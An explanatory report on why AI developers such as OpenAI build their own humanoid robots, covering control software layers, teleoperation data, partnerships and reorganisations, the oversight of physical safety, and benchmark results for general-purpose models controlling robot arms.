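# In-house robotics programmes at AI companies and the safety oversight of humanoid robots

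## The parts of a general-purpose robot and who builds them

A general-purpose robot is meant to do many tasks in many places, whereas an ordinary factory robot repeats one programmed task in a fixed cell. Many of the newer machines are humanoids, with a roughly human body, usually two arms and two legs, because homes and workplaces already suit that shape. Large neural networks control them and learn from images, text and recordings of robots at work. This has drawn chatbot companies into robotics. Some supply models to robot makers, while others want an in-house programme, in which the AI developer controls the body, the data and the model. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is the main example of the second group. A humanoid can hit a person, drop something on them or fall on them, so these companies have to answer for physical harm that a chatbot cannot cause directly.

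### From an instruction to a movement

When someone tells a humanoid robot to put a cup on a shelf, several layers of software turn the instruction into motor commands, with each layer running faster than the one above it.

The top layer is an embodied reasoning model, which interprets the scene, plans the steps and calls other software to carry them out. It receives the camera images and the sentence, finds the cup and the shelf, and splits the job into steps: walk to the table, pick up the cup, carry it over, set it down. After each step it checks the cameras again to see whether the step worked. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes such a model from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and a very similar errand, in which a humanoid called Apollo 2 fetches a watering can and places it in a bin on a low shelf. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025),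 a report by the same laboratory's robotics team, gives an example that needs more planning. Asked to pack a suitcase for London, the planning model checks the itinerary and the weather forecast and chooses a rain jacket before passing on an instruction to pack it. Parada describes tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions, which is very roughly one decision a second.

"Pick up the cup" then goes to a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Figure's *Helix* describes the two-part VLA built by Figure, an American maker of humanoids. The larger part has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). It interprets the scene 7 to 9 times a second and condenses the result into a list of numbers. The smaller part, with 80 million parameters, combines that list with the latest camera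 image and sends out new movement targets 200 times a second. The two parts run on separate chips and do not wait for each other, so the smaller part issues more than twenty targets before the list is updated. If the cup slides a little, the smaller part can still correct the reach because it also receives the camera image. If the change affects whether the robot should take the cup at all, for example because someone is now drinking from it, the correction has to wait for the larger part or for the planner above it.

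*HuGE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a family of humanoid VLAs in which each prediction covers one second of movement, divided into 50 steps.

The targets go next to the low-level controller, fast software on the robot that keeps it balanced and drives its joints. A humanoid needs this layer because its arm and leg movements affect each other. Lifting the cup shifts the robot's balance, and taking a step changes what its hand can reach. In HuGE, the VLA outputs 64 numbers representing a whole-body motion instead of joint positions, plus an open-or-closed value for each hand. A separate controller uses those numbers and the robot's current posture to compute the joint commands. Figure's controller is a small neural network that issues commands 1,000 times a second. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, it replaced 109,504 lines of handwritten code.

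That controller receives the state of the joints and the motion of the robot's base, but no camera input. The layer that reacts fastest to a stumble therefore cannot distinguish a chair from a child, and relies on the slower layers for anything that requires vision.

The last parts are the actuators, the units of motor, gearing and sensors that move the joints. Each actuator turns commands into force and sends its joint's position back to the controller, which issues the next command a thousandth of a second later.

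These rates are Figure's own. The rate for the slow half dates from February 2025, and the Helix 02 announcement calls that half slow without giving a number. The order of magnitude matters more than the exact values because it affects where each layer can run. The layer that keeps the robot upright cannot tolerate a delay of a second, though a planner perhaps can. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University cited in Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica* (2026), points out that large language models are slow and run on remote servers, so the robot depends on a constant connection. He still sees a place for small specialised models on the robot's own computer.

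### How demonstrations become training data

Much of a VLA's training data comes from teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely, either to do a job or to record examples for it to learn from. Typically, the operator wears a headset that tracks their arms, and software maps the arm movements onto the robot's joints. Carnegie Mellon University's *System Implementation* reports using an Apple Vision Pro to record more than 150 such runs for a single task.

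A recording holds the camera images, the robot's posture and the movement the operator commanded at each moment, but not the instruction. Figure added instructions afterwards by cutting the recordings into clips and having another AI model generate an instruction that would have produced the action in each clip. A clip in which the operator lifts a mug onto a shelf, for example, might be labelled "put the cup on the shelf". During training, the network receives the images, the posture and the label, and predicts a movement. The training procedure uses a standard error measure to compare the prediction with what the operator did, then adjusts the network to reduce the difference. Figure trained the first Helix on about 500 hours of such data, which it says is under 5% of the size of earlier VLA datasets.

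Even 500 hours of teleoperation is hard to collect. Liu and colleagues mention that joints overheat during teleoperation and that the robot may then shut down in the middle of a demonstration, which is also a safety problem. Their first training stage instead uses about 1,670 hours of data, mostly first-person recordings of humans, with the rest from simulated robots. Teleoperated humanoids supply only about 418 hours, in the second stage. Human recordings contain no robot joint readings, so the team generated them by replaying the movements on a simulated robot. For the final task, picking up and dropping a cola, they also erased the human arms from the video and drew robot hands in their place. Liu and colleagues report that adding human demonstrations significantly raised the success rate on a real robot.

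Google DeepMind uses data from other robots for the same reason. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* combines data from two kinds of two-armed robot and the Apollo humanoid. The humanoid had the least data of its own and benefited most from the other robots' data. Developers can often train low-level controllers without teleoperation. Figure trained its controller in simulation, using more than 1,000 hours of human motion data.

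Learning by demonstration probably gives a network few direct examples of what to avoid, because careful operators cause few accidents. Information about danger has to come mainly from other sources, such as the general image-and-text model on which the VLA is built, or rules and hardware outside the network.

### Without the fence

A traditional industrial arm works on a fixed base inside a cage. It follows the same path every time, so the engineer who programs it can check the path in advance. A switch on the gate stops the arm when someone enters, and a stopped arm stays where it is. This setup protects people mainly by keeping them away from the arm while it moves.

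A humanoid that walks among people follows whatever path its networks produce for that room at that moment. Figure contrasts controlled industrial settings with homes full of glassware, clothing and scattered toys. Enter.co's *Amazon prepara un nuevo robot doméstico tras Astro* cites the head of an automation trade association, who adds children, pets and stairs. Engineers who want to limit contact forces also have to consider more than the hands, because the robot works with its whole body. In Figure's four-minute demonstration of Helix 02 in a full-sized kitchen, the robot pushes a drawer shut with its hip and raises the dishwasher door with its foot. A walking biped is also only dynamically stable, meaning that it stays upright through continuous powered correction, so cutting its power may make it fall on the person the stop was meant to protect.

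It is hard to judge how reliable such machines are from their makers' films. Figure says the robot in its kitchen film is fully autonomous, with no teleoperation. The Decoder notes in *figure ai shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* that the company gave no error rate or number of attempts, and that the dishes were plastic. Google DeepMind's own figures show that its robots are still slow and clumsy at the fiddliest tasks, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*.

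### Three ways of dividing the work

Google DeepMind supplies the model, and other companies build the robots. *Gemini Robotics 2* describes the model as "the intelligence layer to power any kind of robot". DeepMind's partners include Boston Dynamics, Agile Robots and Apptronik, which makes Apollo 2. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* explains that any developer can use the planning model and specify which VLA or other control interface it may call. Only early-access partners can use the VLAs. One VLA runs entirely on the robot and, according to Parada, adapts to a new two-armed body within hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples.

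This arrangement also divides the safety work. In the model card (a short public document on a model's uses and limits) for that on-robot VLA, Google DeepMind (2026) recommends three layers of protection: an embodied reasoning model to catch instructions whose meaning is dangerous, low-level controllers for balance and force, and protective functions in the hardware. The card does not cover the risks of mobile platforms and whole-body control, because the laboratory evaluated the model mainly on standing two-armed tasks. Somebody else has to build the hardware protections and assess the risks of a robot that walks.

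Figure and Tesla each make the robot's body, record the data and train the model themselves. Figure ended a partnership with OpenAI in February 2025 so that it could develop its own AI. Engadget's *Meta acquires robotics AI startup* mentions that Tesla is converting the part of its Fremont factory that used to make Model S and Model X cars for its Optimus humanoid. A company that does all of this work itself can change the hand, the camera and the network together, and has no outside model supplier that might attach conditions or withdraw.

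OpenAI plans the same combination, but as an AI developer that also builds the body. In November 2026 it dissolved its stand-alone robotics team, moving the researchers into its main research organisation and the hardware staff into its product organisation. It is still pursuing its own humanoid, and the reported target for a first public demonstration is 2027, according to Ryan's *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models*. Any comparison with Figure has to allow for the fact that Figure has working robots, while OpenAI has announced an intention.

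Other large developers fit the scheme less neatly:

- Meta has built a prototype household humanoid with the Chinese company Fourier and has started on a second, according to The Information's *Meta Built Humanoid Prototype With Chinese Startup To Ramp Up Robotics Push*, although its technology chief said in 2025 that the aim was software for other companies to license.
- Amazon bought the humanoid maker Fauna Robotics in March 2026 and, Enter.co reports, is working on a new home robot whose design it has not made public.
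- Nvidia, whose chips run Meta's prototype according to Engadget's *Meta reportedly built a humanoid robot prototype that can do household chores*, also develops AI models and software for robots, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Tests New Way For Claude To Work With Robots* notes.
- Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has concentrated on connecting models to other firms' machines, with a hardware standard that Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard*, describes as open to a handful of companies, and with trials of Claude on an off-the-shelf robot dog, which Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, report.

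### What safety oversight covers

Safety oversight of a humanoid begins with engineering. Engineers limit the robot's force and speed, give it ways to stop without falling, and make its protective functions work with a stated, very low failure rate, a discipline called functional safety. Tests measure how often the robot fails and whether its models recognise a dangerous instruction. Someone at the company then has to decide whether the results are good enough to put the robot among people, and needs the authority to refuse. A regulator may also demand evidence or take the robot off the market.

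Who builds each part of the robot has a large effect on how independent these checks are of one another. When Google DeepMind supplies a model to Apptronik, each company has reason to examine the other's part, though each may also assume that the other has dealt with a hazard. In an in-house programme, one company does the engineering, runs the tests and makes the decision. Unless it brings in outsiders, the regulator's check is the only one of the four that the company's management does not control.

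## Why AI developers build their own robots

An AI developer that wants its models in robots can license them to a company that already makes the machines. If it builds the body as well, it has to pay for motors, gears, test rigs and eventually a factory, and it becomes responsible for the hardware protections. Developers do it anyway for four main reasons. First, robots produce training data that developers can't download. Second, the design of the body affects what a model can learn from that data. Third, a partner that makes the body can end the partnership. Fourth, a developer that is building data centres has its own work for robots to do. OpenAI's history is relevant to all four reasons, and it began with an attempt to use almost no real robot data.

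### The robot hand and the closure of the first team

OpenAI's first robotics team became known for Dactyl, a project to teach a robotic hand to manipulate objects. Huxiu's *OpenAI 重新造机器人* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the company's job postings, describes how the team took an existing product, the Shadow Dexterous Hand, and trained the network that controlled it in simulation, where many copies of the hand could practise in parallel. Because no simulator matches a real hand exactly, the team varied the friction, weights, delays and disturbances between practice runs. A network that can control thousands of slightly inaccurate simulated hands has a fair chance of controlling the real one, which is in effect another variation. By 2019 the hand could solve a Rubik's Cube, in roughly four minutes according to Urwin's *OpenAI Appears to Be Entering Its Robotics Era* (2025).

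OpenAI closed the team in October 2020. Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who had led the work, disclosed this only in 2021, as DeepLearning.AI's news item *Bye Bye Bots* reported at the time. The delay is probably why some later accounts, including eWeek's *Sam Altman Revives OpenAI’s Robotics Ambitions in Hiring Push*, date the closure to 2021.

People at OpenAI have explained the decision in different ways. Fortune's *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reports that Zaremba cited the shortage of robot data and a more efficient path to artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI with roughly human abilities). At the time, a spokesperson said only that OpenAI wanted to "refocus the team on other projects", according to Business Insider reporting quoted in Briefly's *Inside OpenAI's renewed push into robotics*. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said on a podcast with Bill Gates in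 early 2024 that "we were dealing with bad simulators and breaking tendons" (the cables that pull the fingers), as quoted in *OpenAI wants to implant its ChatGPT-style tech into humanoid robots* (O'Brien, 2024). He added that the company had needed "intelligence and cognition" first, and could work out afterwards how to adapt it to a body.

These explanations are compatible, but they point to different remedies. A company that lacked data should collect more. If its hardware kept breaking, it should get better hardware, perhaps by designing its own. If the robots lacked intelligence, it could reasonably put off robotics until its language models improved. OpenAI has since done all of these things, and much of the confusion about its robotics strategy comes from its emphasising different ones at different times.

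### Data that only a running robot produces

Language models had a large head start because people had already written the training data and put it online. No comparable data exists for touch. A video of someone picking up an egg shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press. A robot doing the same job can record its joint angles, the effort of each motor, the command it received and what happened next, all timed by the same clock. If the egg slips, the recording includes the sensor readings from just before, which a network must learn to recognise if it is to tighten its grip in time.

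Whoever runs a robot has the record of what it does. Humanoid Guide's *OpenAI confirms it will build its own humanoid robot*, which relays a Forbes report, gives examples such as what a robot attempted, how hard it gripped and what moved as a result. A developer that only supplies the model gets these records only if its contract provides for them, and only while the contract lasts. Huxiu argues that under such an arrangement the most valuable data, which covers failures, physical contact and the model acting on its own, ends up in other companies' systems.

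OpenAI began collecting its own data in February 2025, when it set up a laboratory in San Francisco. Business Insider revealed the lab's existence in January 2026. According to the passages Briefly quotes from that report, the lab employs around 100 data collectors, shares a building with the company's finance team, and is teaching a robotic arm to do household tasks as a step towards a humanoid. TMTPost's *OpenAI Builds Humanoid Robotics Lab, Expands More Than Fourfold Since Launch* (2026) repeats the claim that the lab has more than quadrupled in size. Gizmochina, also working from the original report, adds that the lab runs 24 hours a day and has at least a dozen robotics engineers. All of this comes from unnamed insiders, one of whom also said that none of OpenAI's hardware projects was part of its core mission at that point.

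Figure trained its first Helix model on roughly 500 hours of data. If each of the lab's hundred collectors recorded one usable hour per shift, the lab would collect that much in five working days. This comparison gives only a rough idea of scale, because the actual yield per shift is not public and hours recorded on a fixed arm are less useful for training a walking robot than hours recorded on a humanoid.

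OpenAI's job postings suggest that it runs its robot data collection more like a production line than a laboratory. *Operations Manager, Data Acquisition* describes a system of robotic stations, "a large managed workforce" and facilities. *Operations Program Manager* covers the daily running of "our data collection facilities". According to Huxiu, managers are to track utilisation, cycle time, throughput, downtime and operator productivity, and a field engineer is to keep a large set of stations running with almost no tolerance for stoppages.

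This is nearly the reverse of the Dactyl approach, although OpenAI has not given up on simulation. According to The Decoder, the robotics roles in WIRED's 2025 report on OpenAI's hiring covered both teleoperation and simulation.

The argument from data has two limits. First, a laboratory can collect data only on tasks it thinks to stage, so it misses others that robots meet at work. Infobae reports that Russ Tedrake, an MIT professor who runs the start-up Walden Robotics, told Fortune that robotics companies still have something the AI laboratories lack, which is robots already working in real places such as factories. Second, and more important for an in-house programme, a developer needs to operate robots to own the data, but it does not need to design them. OpenAI could fill a building with purchased robot arms and keep every recording. The shortage of data therefore explains the hundred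 collectors quite well, but not why the company is also hiring people to design gears.

### How the body limits what a model can learn

The argument for designing a robot's gears in-house is that a model learns the robot's physical characteristics along with the task. Huxiu lists several ways this happens.

An arm whose joints have little torque (turning force) accelerates and brakes slowly, so every demonstration recorded on it is slow, and the network learns slow movements. If a motor weakens as it warms up, it will carry out the same command differently after two hours of work, and a policy (the trained mapping from what the robot senses to what it does) that was reliable at first may become unreliable.

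Gears have some play, a small angle through which one wheel can turn before it pushes the next. Play of a tenth of a degree in a shoulder joint lets a hand 60 centimetres away move by about a millimetre. That hardly matters for picking up a mug, but it can keep a plug from going into a socket. If the joint's only position sensor is on the motor side of the gears, the recording will not contain this error, and the network has to learn to tolerate it without measuring it.

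Gearing also affects how well a robot can sense touch. A joint is backdrivable if pushing the arm turns the motor. With low gearing, an outside push reaches the motor fairly directly, and the motor's current gives a usable estimate of the force. High gearing lets a small motor lift more, but the motor's inertia, as felt at the hand, grows with the square of the gear ratio, so a ratio of 100 to 1 makes it ten thousand times larger. This inertia and the friction in the gears hide light contacts, so the recordings contain less information about touch, however many hours the operators put in.

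The position and speed of the sensors set a similar limit, because training cannot teach a network to respond to something the sensors did not detect. For example, a camera in the wrist may still see an object after the hand closes around it and blocks the view of a camera in the head.

A team that buys its robots has to train around such faults, while one that makes them can move the camera or change the gears and then train the next model on a body that is easier to learn. OpenAI's *Firmware Engineer, Robotics* attributes the company's progress to this kind of "co-design between robotics hardware and ML research". The company's other postings fit the claim. According to Huxiu, an actuator designer is to balance torque for a given weight, backdrivability, inertia, reliability and cost in custom joints. Separate specialists are to design the gears and the electromagnetic parts of the motors,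 and others are to build test rigs that load an actuator and measure its torque, temperature and endurance. OpenAI's *Technical Program Manager, Actuators* makes one person responsible for the joints from system goals to production readiness.

These postings show that OpenAI believes in co-design and is willing to fund it, but not that a robot designed this way learns better than a bought one. Co-design also has an obvious drawback, because each time the team changes the hand, its older recordings no longer match the hardware. Google DeepMind's results suggest that the loss is partial, since its humanoid benefited from data recorded on quite different robots. But those results also weaken the case for co-design, because the exact body matters less if skills carry over between bodies that easily.

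The argument for building robots in-house is probably strongest for work that depends on fine contact. In one small trial that Huxiu cites, OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra almost always picked up and placed blocks successfully but usually failed to fit puzzle pieces. Better gears and fingertips might help with the puzzle, but so might a better model, and the trial does not show whether the hardware or the model caused the failures.

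### Figure's departure

For several years OpenAI took the cheaper route of backing other companies' robots. Its start-up fund led a $23.5 million funding round for the humanoid maker 1X in 2023, according to Huxiu. In February 2024 the fund joined Jeff Bezos, Microsoft, Nvidia and others in investing $675 million in Figure. OpenAI agreed to build specialised models for Figure's robots, while Figure would handle the hardware. Figure said the models would let its robots "process and reason from language", as O'Brien reported.

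About a month after the Figure deal, OpenAI also started to rebuild its robotics team. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Is Rebooting Its Robotics Team* (2024) carries the May 2024 Forbes report that revealed the team, which was then about two months old. Two of Forbes's sources said that OpenAI meant to coexist with robot makers and supply technology for them to integrate, and a job listing mentioned "external partners". Those sources were unsure whether the company would make hardware, which it had struggled with before.

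Figure ended its partnership with OpenAI in February 2025. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, argued that a company trying to make robots work at scale in the real world has to integrate the AI with its particular hardware and cannot outsource either. Soon afterwards Figure released its own model, Helix. After about a year, OpenAI had lost its best-known way to put its models in a humanoid robot, despite its fund's investment in Figure. A shareholding does not by itself give an investor's engineers access to the robots or the recordings.

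OpenAI had already begun turning to hardware when Figure left, although the San Francisco lab opened that same month. In January 2025 OpenAI filed a trademark application that mentioned "user-programmable humanoid robots", according to Urwin, and began advertising robotics roles again. The Decoder's *OpenAI takes another shot at building robots* describes the first three jobs, one of which covered gearboxes and motors. The split may have strengthened a decision that OpenAI had already partly made. Figure may also have left partly because OpenAI, its supplier, was starting to look like a competitor, although Adcock did not give that as his reason.

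His actual reason applies to OpenAI as well. If a robot maker cannot safely depend on another company's AI, an AI developer has the same reason to worry about depending on another company's robot. Once one of them makes both the AI and the robot, the other loses a partner and gains a competitor.

### Robots for its own data centres

A new robot is usually a poor product. It is slow, it needs people to step in, and a paying customer will compare it with the worker or machine it would replace. A developer that uses the robot on its own sites can tolerate these problems for longer because it also gets recordings of the robot at work. OpenAI has plenty of suitable work because it is building data centres on a very large scale. Huxiu points out that, as its own first customer, OpenAI would have the robots, the tasks and the resulting data together, a combination that outside partnerships rarely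 provide.

OpenAI's stated order of plans fits this. In the firmware posting, the near-term aim is robots that "support skilled workers to build our future infrastructure", and the long-term aim is a personal robot for everyone. Altman used much the same words when he called for applicants in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots*. Huxiu reports that Business Insider also named data centres among the early applications.

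However, such a site may not need a humanoid. Asked on the Sources podcast whether OpenAI was developing humanoids or machines for data centres, Altman answered "Both", which suggests that they may be different machines. He makes the familiar argument for humanoids that people have designed homes, workplaces and tools for human bodies. That argument supports a robot meant to work in many places eventually, but a company can alter the racks and doors in its own buildings to suit a robot on wheels. Huxiu describes the data-centre environment as relatively structured, which is true of a finished server hall but not of a building site that changes from day to day.

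A developer that is its own customer also loses an outside check. An outside buyer has some reason to ask for test results before letting a heavy machine work near its staff. If the developer uses the robot itself, the company that wants the data would also decide when the robot is fit to work, and the people working closest to the robot would be the company's own employees or those of its contractors.

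### What the body costs

OpenAI advertised a growing number of robotics jobs during 2026. Humanoid Guide's *OpenAI robotics hiring expands, raising stakes for humanoids* relays a count of 11 open roles in San Francisco in the spring, including an actuator designer, a 3D-printing technician and an operations manager for data collection. Huxiu gives the same figure for May and found 27 on 19 September by searching the careers page for "robotics". Forbes counted 19 in San Francisco roughly between those dates, four of them for actuators. The counting methods differ and advertised jobs may not be filled, so the trend is more reliable than any of the figures.

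The kinds of jobs also changed. The later listings include a commercial lawyer for robotics, safety engineers, and a supply-chain manager whose job is to take the company from development through pilot production to high-volume manufacturing.

Altman made the plan explicit on 26 August 2026, when he told the journalist Alex Heath, "We will definitely do a humanoid" (Mossalgue, *Altman says OpenAI will build humanoids, opening a path beyond software*). He later told Fortune, "I think we'll have a cool demo in 2027", and warned that humanoids would not be a common sight on the streets for several more years (*OpenAI enters humanoid robot race as Altman teases demo for 2027*, 2026). He declined to describe the body, which he considers less important than the brain. *OpenAI Is Building A Humanoid Robot* (Parvez, 2026) reports that he also considers the brain the harder part.

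Tesla's experience suggests that humanoids may be hard to make in quantity. The company began producing its Optimus humanoid about five years after announcing it. Humanoid Guide, citing Forbes, reported that Tesla had still not shipped one to a customer and had missed a target of about 10,000 units for 2025. Elon Musk has called Optimus Tesla's hardest product to scale, because most of the components and their supply chain are new. OpenAI would also have to learn how to run factories, which Tesla already knew how to do.

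Much of the difficulty is in the joints. Forbes cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that actuators make up 40 to 60 per cent of the cost of a humanoid's parts. Few companies make the precision gears and screws inside them, and processing of the rare-earth magnets for the motors depends heavily on China. OpenAI has so far responded by looking for American suppliers. Its *Request for Proposals (RFP) U.S. Hardware Manufacturing* (2026), issued in January, covers consumer devices and data centres as well as robots. For robots, the company wants parts that are mostly hard to buy: actuators, precision bearings, strain wave gears (compact, high-ratio gears with very little play), gearboxes, motors, permanent magnets and power electronics. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks US Suppliers for Planned Robotics, AI Device Push* (2026) noted that OpenAI did not say how much it would spend.

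The timetable in the request is slower than Altman's. OpenAI planned to choose suppliers in March 2027 and start joint planning in April 2027, though it expected some partnerships to begin earlier. It describes moving production to the United States as a ten-year effort. A demonstration needs only a few robots, which engineers can assemble from whatever parts they can get. So the 2027 target may well be realistic, but meeting it would be little evidence that OpenAI can make thousands of robots that are all equally safe.

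Demand for humanoids on this timescale is also in question. In 2024 the venture capitalist Whitney Rockley told O'Brien that she was keeping to other kinds of robot, and expected humanoids to take "decades upon decades". Shipments have grown quickly since then, rising 272 per cent globally in the first half of 2026 according to *OpenAI Is Making A Humanoid Robot*, Koetsier's short summary of the Forbes story. This growth suggests that there is a market for humanoids, but it also means that OpenAI has more and more robots it could buy instead of building its own.

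### One model for many bodies

Google DeepMind has drawn the opposite conclusion from much the same facts. It supplies its models to several robot makers and lets them build the machines. Those partners pay for the factories and carry most of the risk that a particular design fails. If one of them ends the partnership, as Figure did with OpenAI, DeepMind still has the others, and its model was never fitted to a single robot design.

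Supplying models for partners' robots relies on skills carrying over from one robot to another. DeepMind's on-robot model adapts quickly to new two-armed machines, which is fairly good evidence that they do. If a developer can adapt its model to a new body with an afternoon of teleoperation, designing its own robot to avoid that work looks needlessly expensive. But the evidence comes mainly from robots that stand still, and a model that adapts to a body may not make the best use of it. A supplier that finds a robot's fingertips aren't sensitive enough for a job can ask its partner to change them, but has to wait for the new ones.

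An AI company can follow the supplier strategy and still work with hardware. DeepMind does not manufacture robots, but it uses robots of its own to collect data and, according to a note on Humanoid Guide, has hired Aaron Saunders, the former chief technology officer of Boston Dynamics. This approach answers most of the data argument for building robots in-house and all of the argument about partners leaving. The company gives up co-design and exclusive control over the recordings that partners' robots make in the field.

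Building robots in-house removes a second company's scrutiny but has one advantage for safety. A developer with a single robot design can test it thoroughly and change the hardware when a test goes badly. An AI model supplied to other robot makers may end up on machines with different weights, speeds and stopping behaviour, and each combination needs its own assessment.

### The reorganisation of November 2026

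On 13 November 2026 Shao reported that OpenAI had disbanded its stand-alone robotics team, and the company confirmed it. The robotics researchers joined the main research organisation under Mark Chen, the chief research officer. The applied robotics and hardware teams joined the Applied organisation, which handles products and reports to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The company had already booked a stand at CoRL, a robotics conference held in Austin that week, but Fortune's reporter found it empty.

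OpenAI presented the move as a way to speed up robotics and attributed it to a change in its thinking about research. The team had grown out of a world simulation programme led by Aditya Ramesh, according to The Decoder. At the start of the year, its researchers expected to build on Sora, the company's video generator. They reasoned that a model has to learn a good deal of physics to predict how a scene will look in the next second, and that a robot could use such predictions to choose its actions. Since then, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune, general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra had turned out to be directly applicable to robots. Guanya Shi of Carnegie Mellon takes this to mean that OpenAI now regards robotics as "no longer a special problem", and more as an application of general intelligence, like coding or legal work.

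The other explanation is money. Altman had told staff the year before to abandon "side quests", and OpenAI had already dropped Sora to free computing power. Shao cites reports of a $10.9 billion operating loss in the latest quarter, with a new funding round under way and a possible stock-market flotation in early 2027. Closing a separate team with its own research agenda is an obvious way to save money in those circumstances. This explanation and OpenAI's can both be true, and public information doesn't show how much each mattered.

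If a general model can take over the robot's reasoning, there is less need for a separate group training models only for robots, and the argument from data is weaker, at least for planning. But Pete Florence, a co-founder of Generalist, a start-up that trains general models for robots, told Fortune it was not clear that any current model would dominate robotics in the long run, according to Infobae. Both Florence and OpenAI have an interest in the answer.

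The hardware work has no such substitute, because a better language model does not produce a gearbox. OpenAI says it remains committed to general-purpose robots, and its recruitment gives some support to that. The firmware posting was still online on 28 November, fifteen days after the Fortune report, with a salary of $380,000 to $445,000. OpenAI still listed the job under "Robotics" and still promised co-design between hardware and machine-learning research. This is weak evidence, because companies sometimes forget to take advertisements down. Whoever takes the job will presumably work in Brockman's organisation, while most of the machine-learning researchers involved in the co-design now report to Chen.

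## General-purpose models that control robots directly

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 for work such as programming, web browsing and mathematics. Within days, people had connected it to robot arms and found that it could control them without further training. OpenAI gave this as its reason for the November reorganisation. If a general model replaces a VLA, a developer may need fewer demonstrations, but the robot's behaviour then depends on a model that OpenAI built mainly for work on a computer.

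### From a prompt to a movement

Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* traces the use of language models in robotics to SayCan, a Google system from April 2022. SayCan's language model only planned tasks, such as breaking down how to clean a spill into steps, while Astra can also produce the robot's movements.

A pilot study in *VICTR* (2026), a paper on robots that learn from examples in their prompt, shows how this works with a pair of arms. Astra received the instruction, live images from a head camera and two wrist cameras, and the measured state of the arms. It replied with numbers for how far each hand should move and turn over the next one to three seconds. Separate software carried out the movement, then Astra received new images and planned the next movement. If a hand had closed beside a block instead of around it, the new images would show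 the mistake and the model could try again.

A general model can also write a program that moves the robot. In *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (2026), Astra had to make a robot press a lift button. In simulation, giving Astra a full description of the robot's geometry and cameras cut the average time by 57.4 per cent, compared with giving it only the control functions. Records of earlier experience, with images matched to actions and joint states, cut it by 68.6 per cent. During these experiments, Astra wrote, unprompted, a short program that used the camera to correct the movement as it went. The researchers could save and reuse such a program. In 12 trials on the real robot, the description and the simulated experience each cut the time by about half.

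Nvidia had already let coding agents develop control programs on real arms in June 2026, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA AI Robots Learn To Install Graphics Cards Without Human Help*. The agents wrote code, ran it, studied the failures and kept what worked. The arms eventually cut zip ties and pushed graphics cards into their slots, with a 99 per cent success rate when up to eight attempts were allowed at each subtask. One agent working alone needed nearly five hours to master a task. Most of the delay comes before the robot starts its job, whereas a model that chooses each movement adds a delay to each one.

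### The Nvidia and Robocurve results

The best-known figure for Astra's skill comes from an Nvidia study, which *Pretraining Knows What, Simulation Teaches How* (2026) cites as *Astranomy*, by Yang, Khetan and Zhang. Nvidia's study used RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tasks such as selecting, stacking and turning objects. unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded 74.8 per cent of the time when it ran as an agent in a continuous session of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Nvidia had not fine-tuned it on robot data. The same model succeeded 66.3 per cent of the time under a simpler arrangement that Nvidia calls a direct policy.

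News reports compared the 74.8 per cent with the best specialised model's 51.0 per cent, a score taken from the benchmark's public leaderboard rather than from Nvidia's own tests. The two specialised models that Nvidia tested, Cosmos3-Nano-Policy and π0.5, scored 36.8 and 28.0 per cent.

Another team's run on the same tasks gave Astra a smaller lead. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports 57.1 per cent for Astra on a standard budget and 69.2 per cent on ten times that. Both studies list π0.5 at 28.0 per cent, so their results for Astra probably differ because of how each team connected it and how much computation they allowed. Astra beat the specialised models in both studies, but the size of its lead depends a good deal on how much the user is willing to spend. In Nvidia's study, the agent cost about $36.40 per successful task, compared with $1.96 for the direct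 policy.

Robocurve, an independent company that evaluates AI models on robots, ran the block and puzzle trials mentioned earlier. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) dates Robocurve's report to 4 September, the day after Astra's release. Astra succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts with the block and 2 of 20 with the puzzle piece, according to Huxiu. With so few attempts, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, roughly 75 to 100 per cent for the block and 1 to 32 per cent for the puzzle, but they don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Robocurve's co-founder Jay Chooi told Understanding Robots that Fable 5, an Anthropic model, succeeded only 5 per cent of the time on a task that involved placing a block in a bowl, compared with 95 per cent for Astra.

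Astra shows the same weakness on RoboDojo, a larger simulated benchmark. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), it came first with an average success rate of 22 per cent, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 was below 1 per cent. But on precision tasks Astra succeeded 4 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for GalaxeaVLA, a specialised model. Astra made up for this on tasks that need general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* points out that Astra could have lost first place if the benchmark had included a couple more tasks of the kind it does badly.

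### Robots with legs

A humanoid may fall while it waits for its next command, unlike an arm bolted to a table, so general models still depend on other software to control humanoids.

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study for Anthropic, tested twelve models from several developers two months before Astra's release. It compared several ways of connecting a model to a robot. The model could set the motor forces itself, write a controller, train one, or give commands to a separate network already trained to walk. Models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, and no model ever got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor. The researchers paused the simulator while each model worked out its reply. They estimated that real-time control would need about 83 commands a second, but the models could send only one every few seconds.

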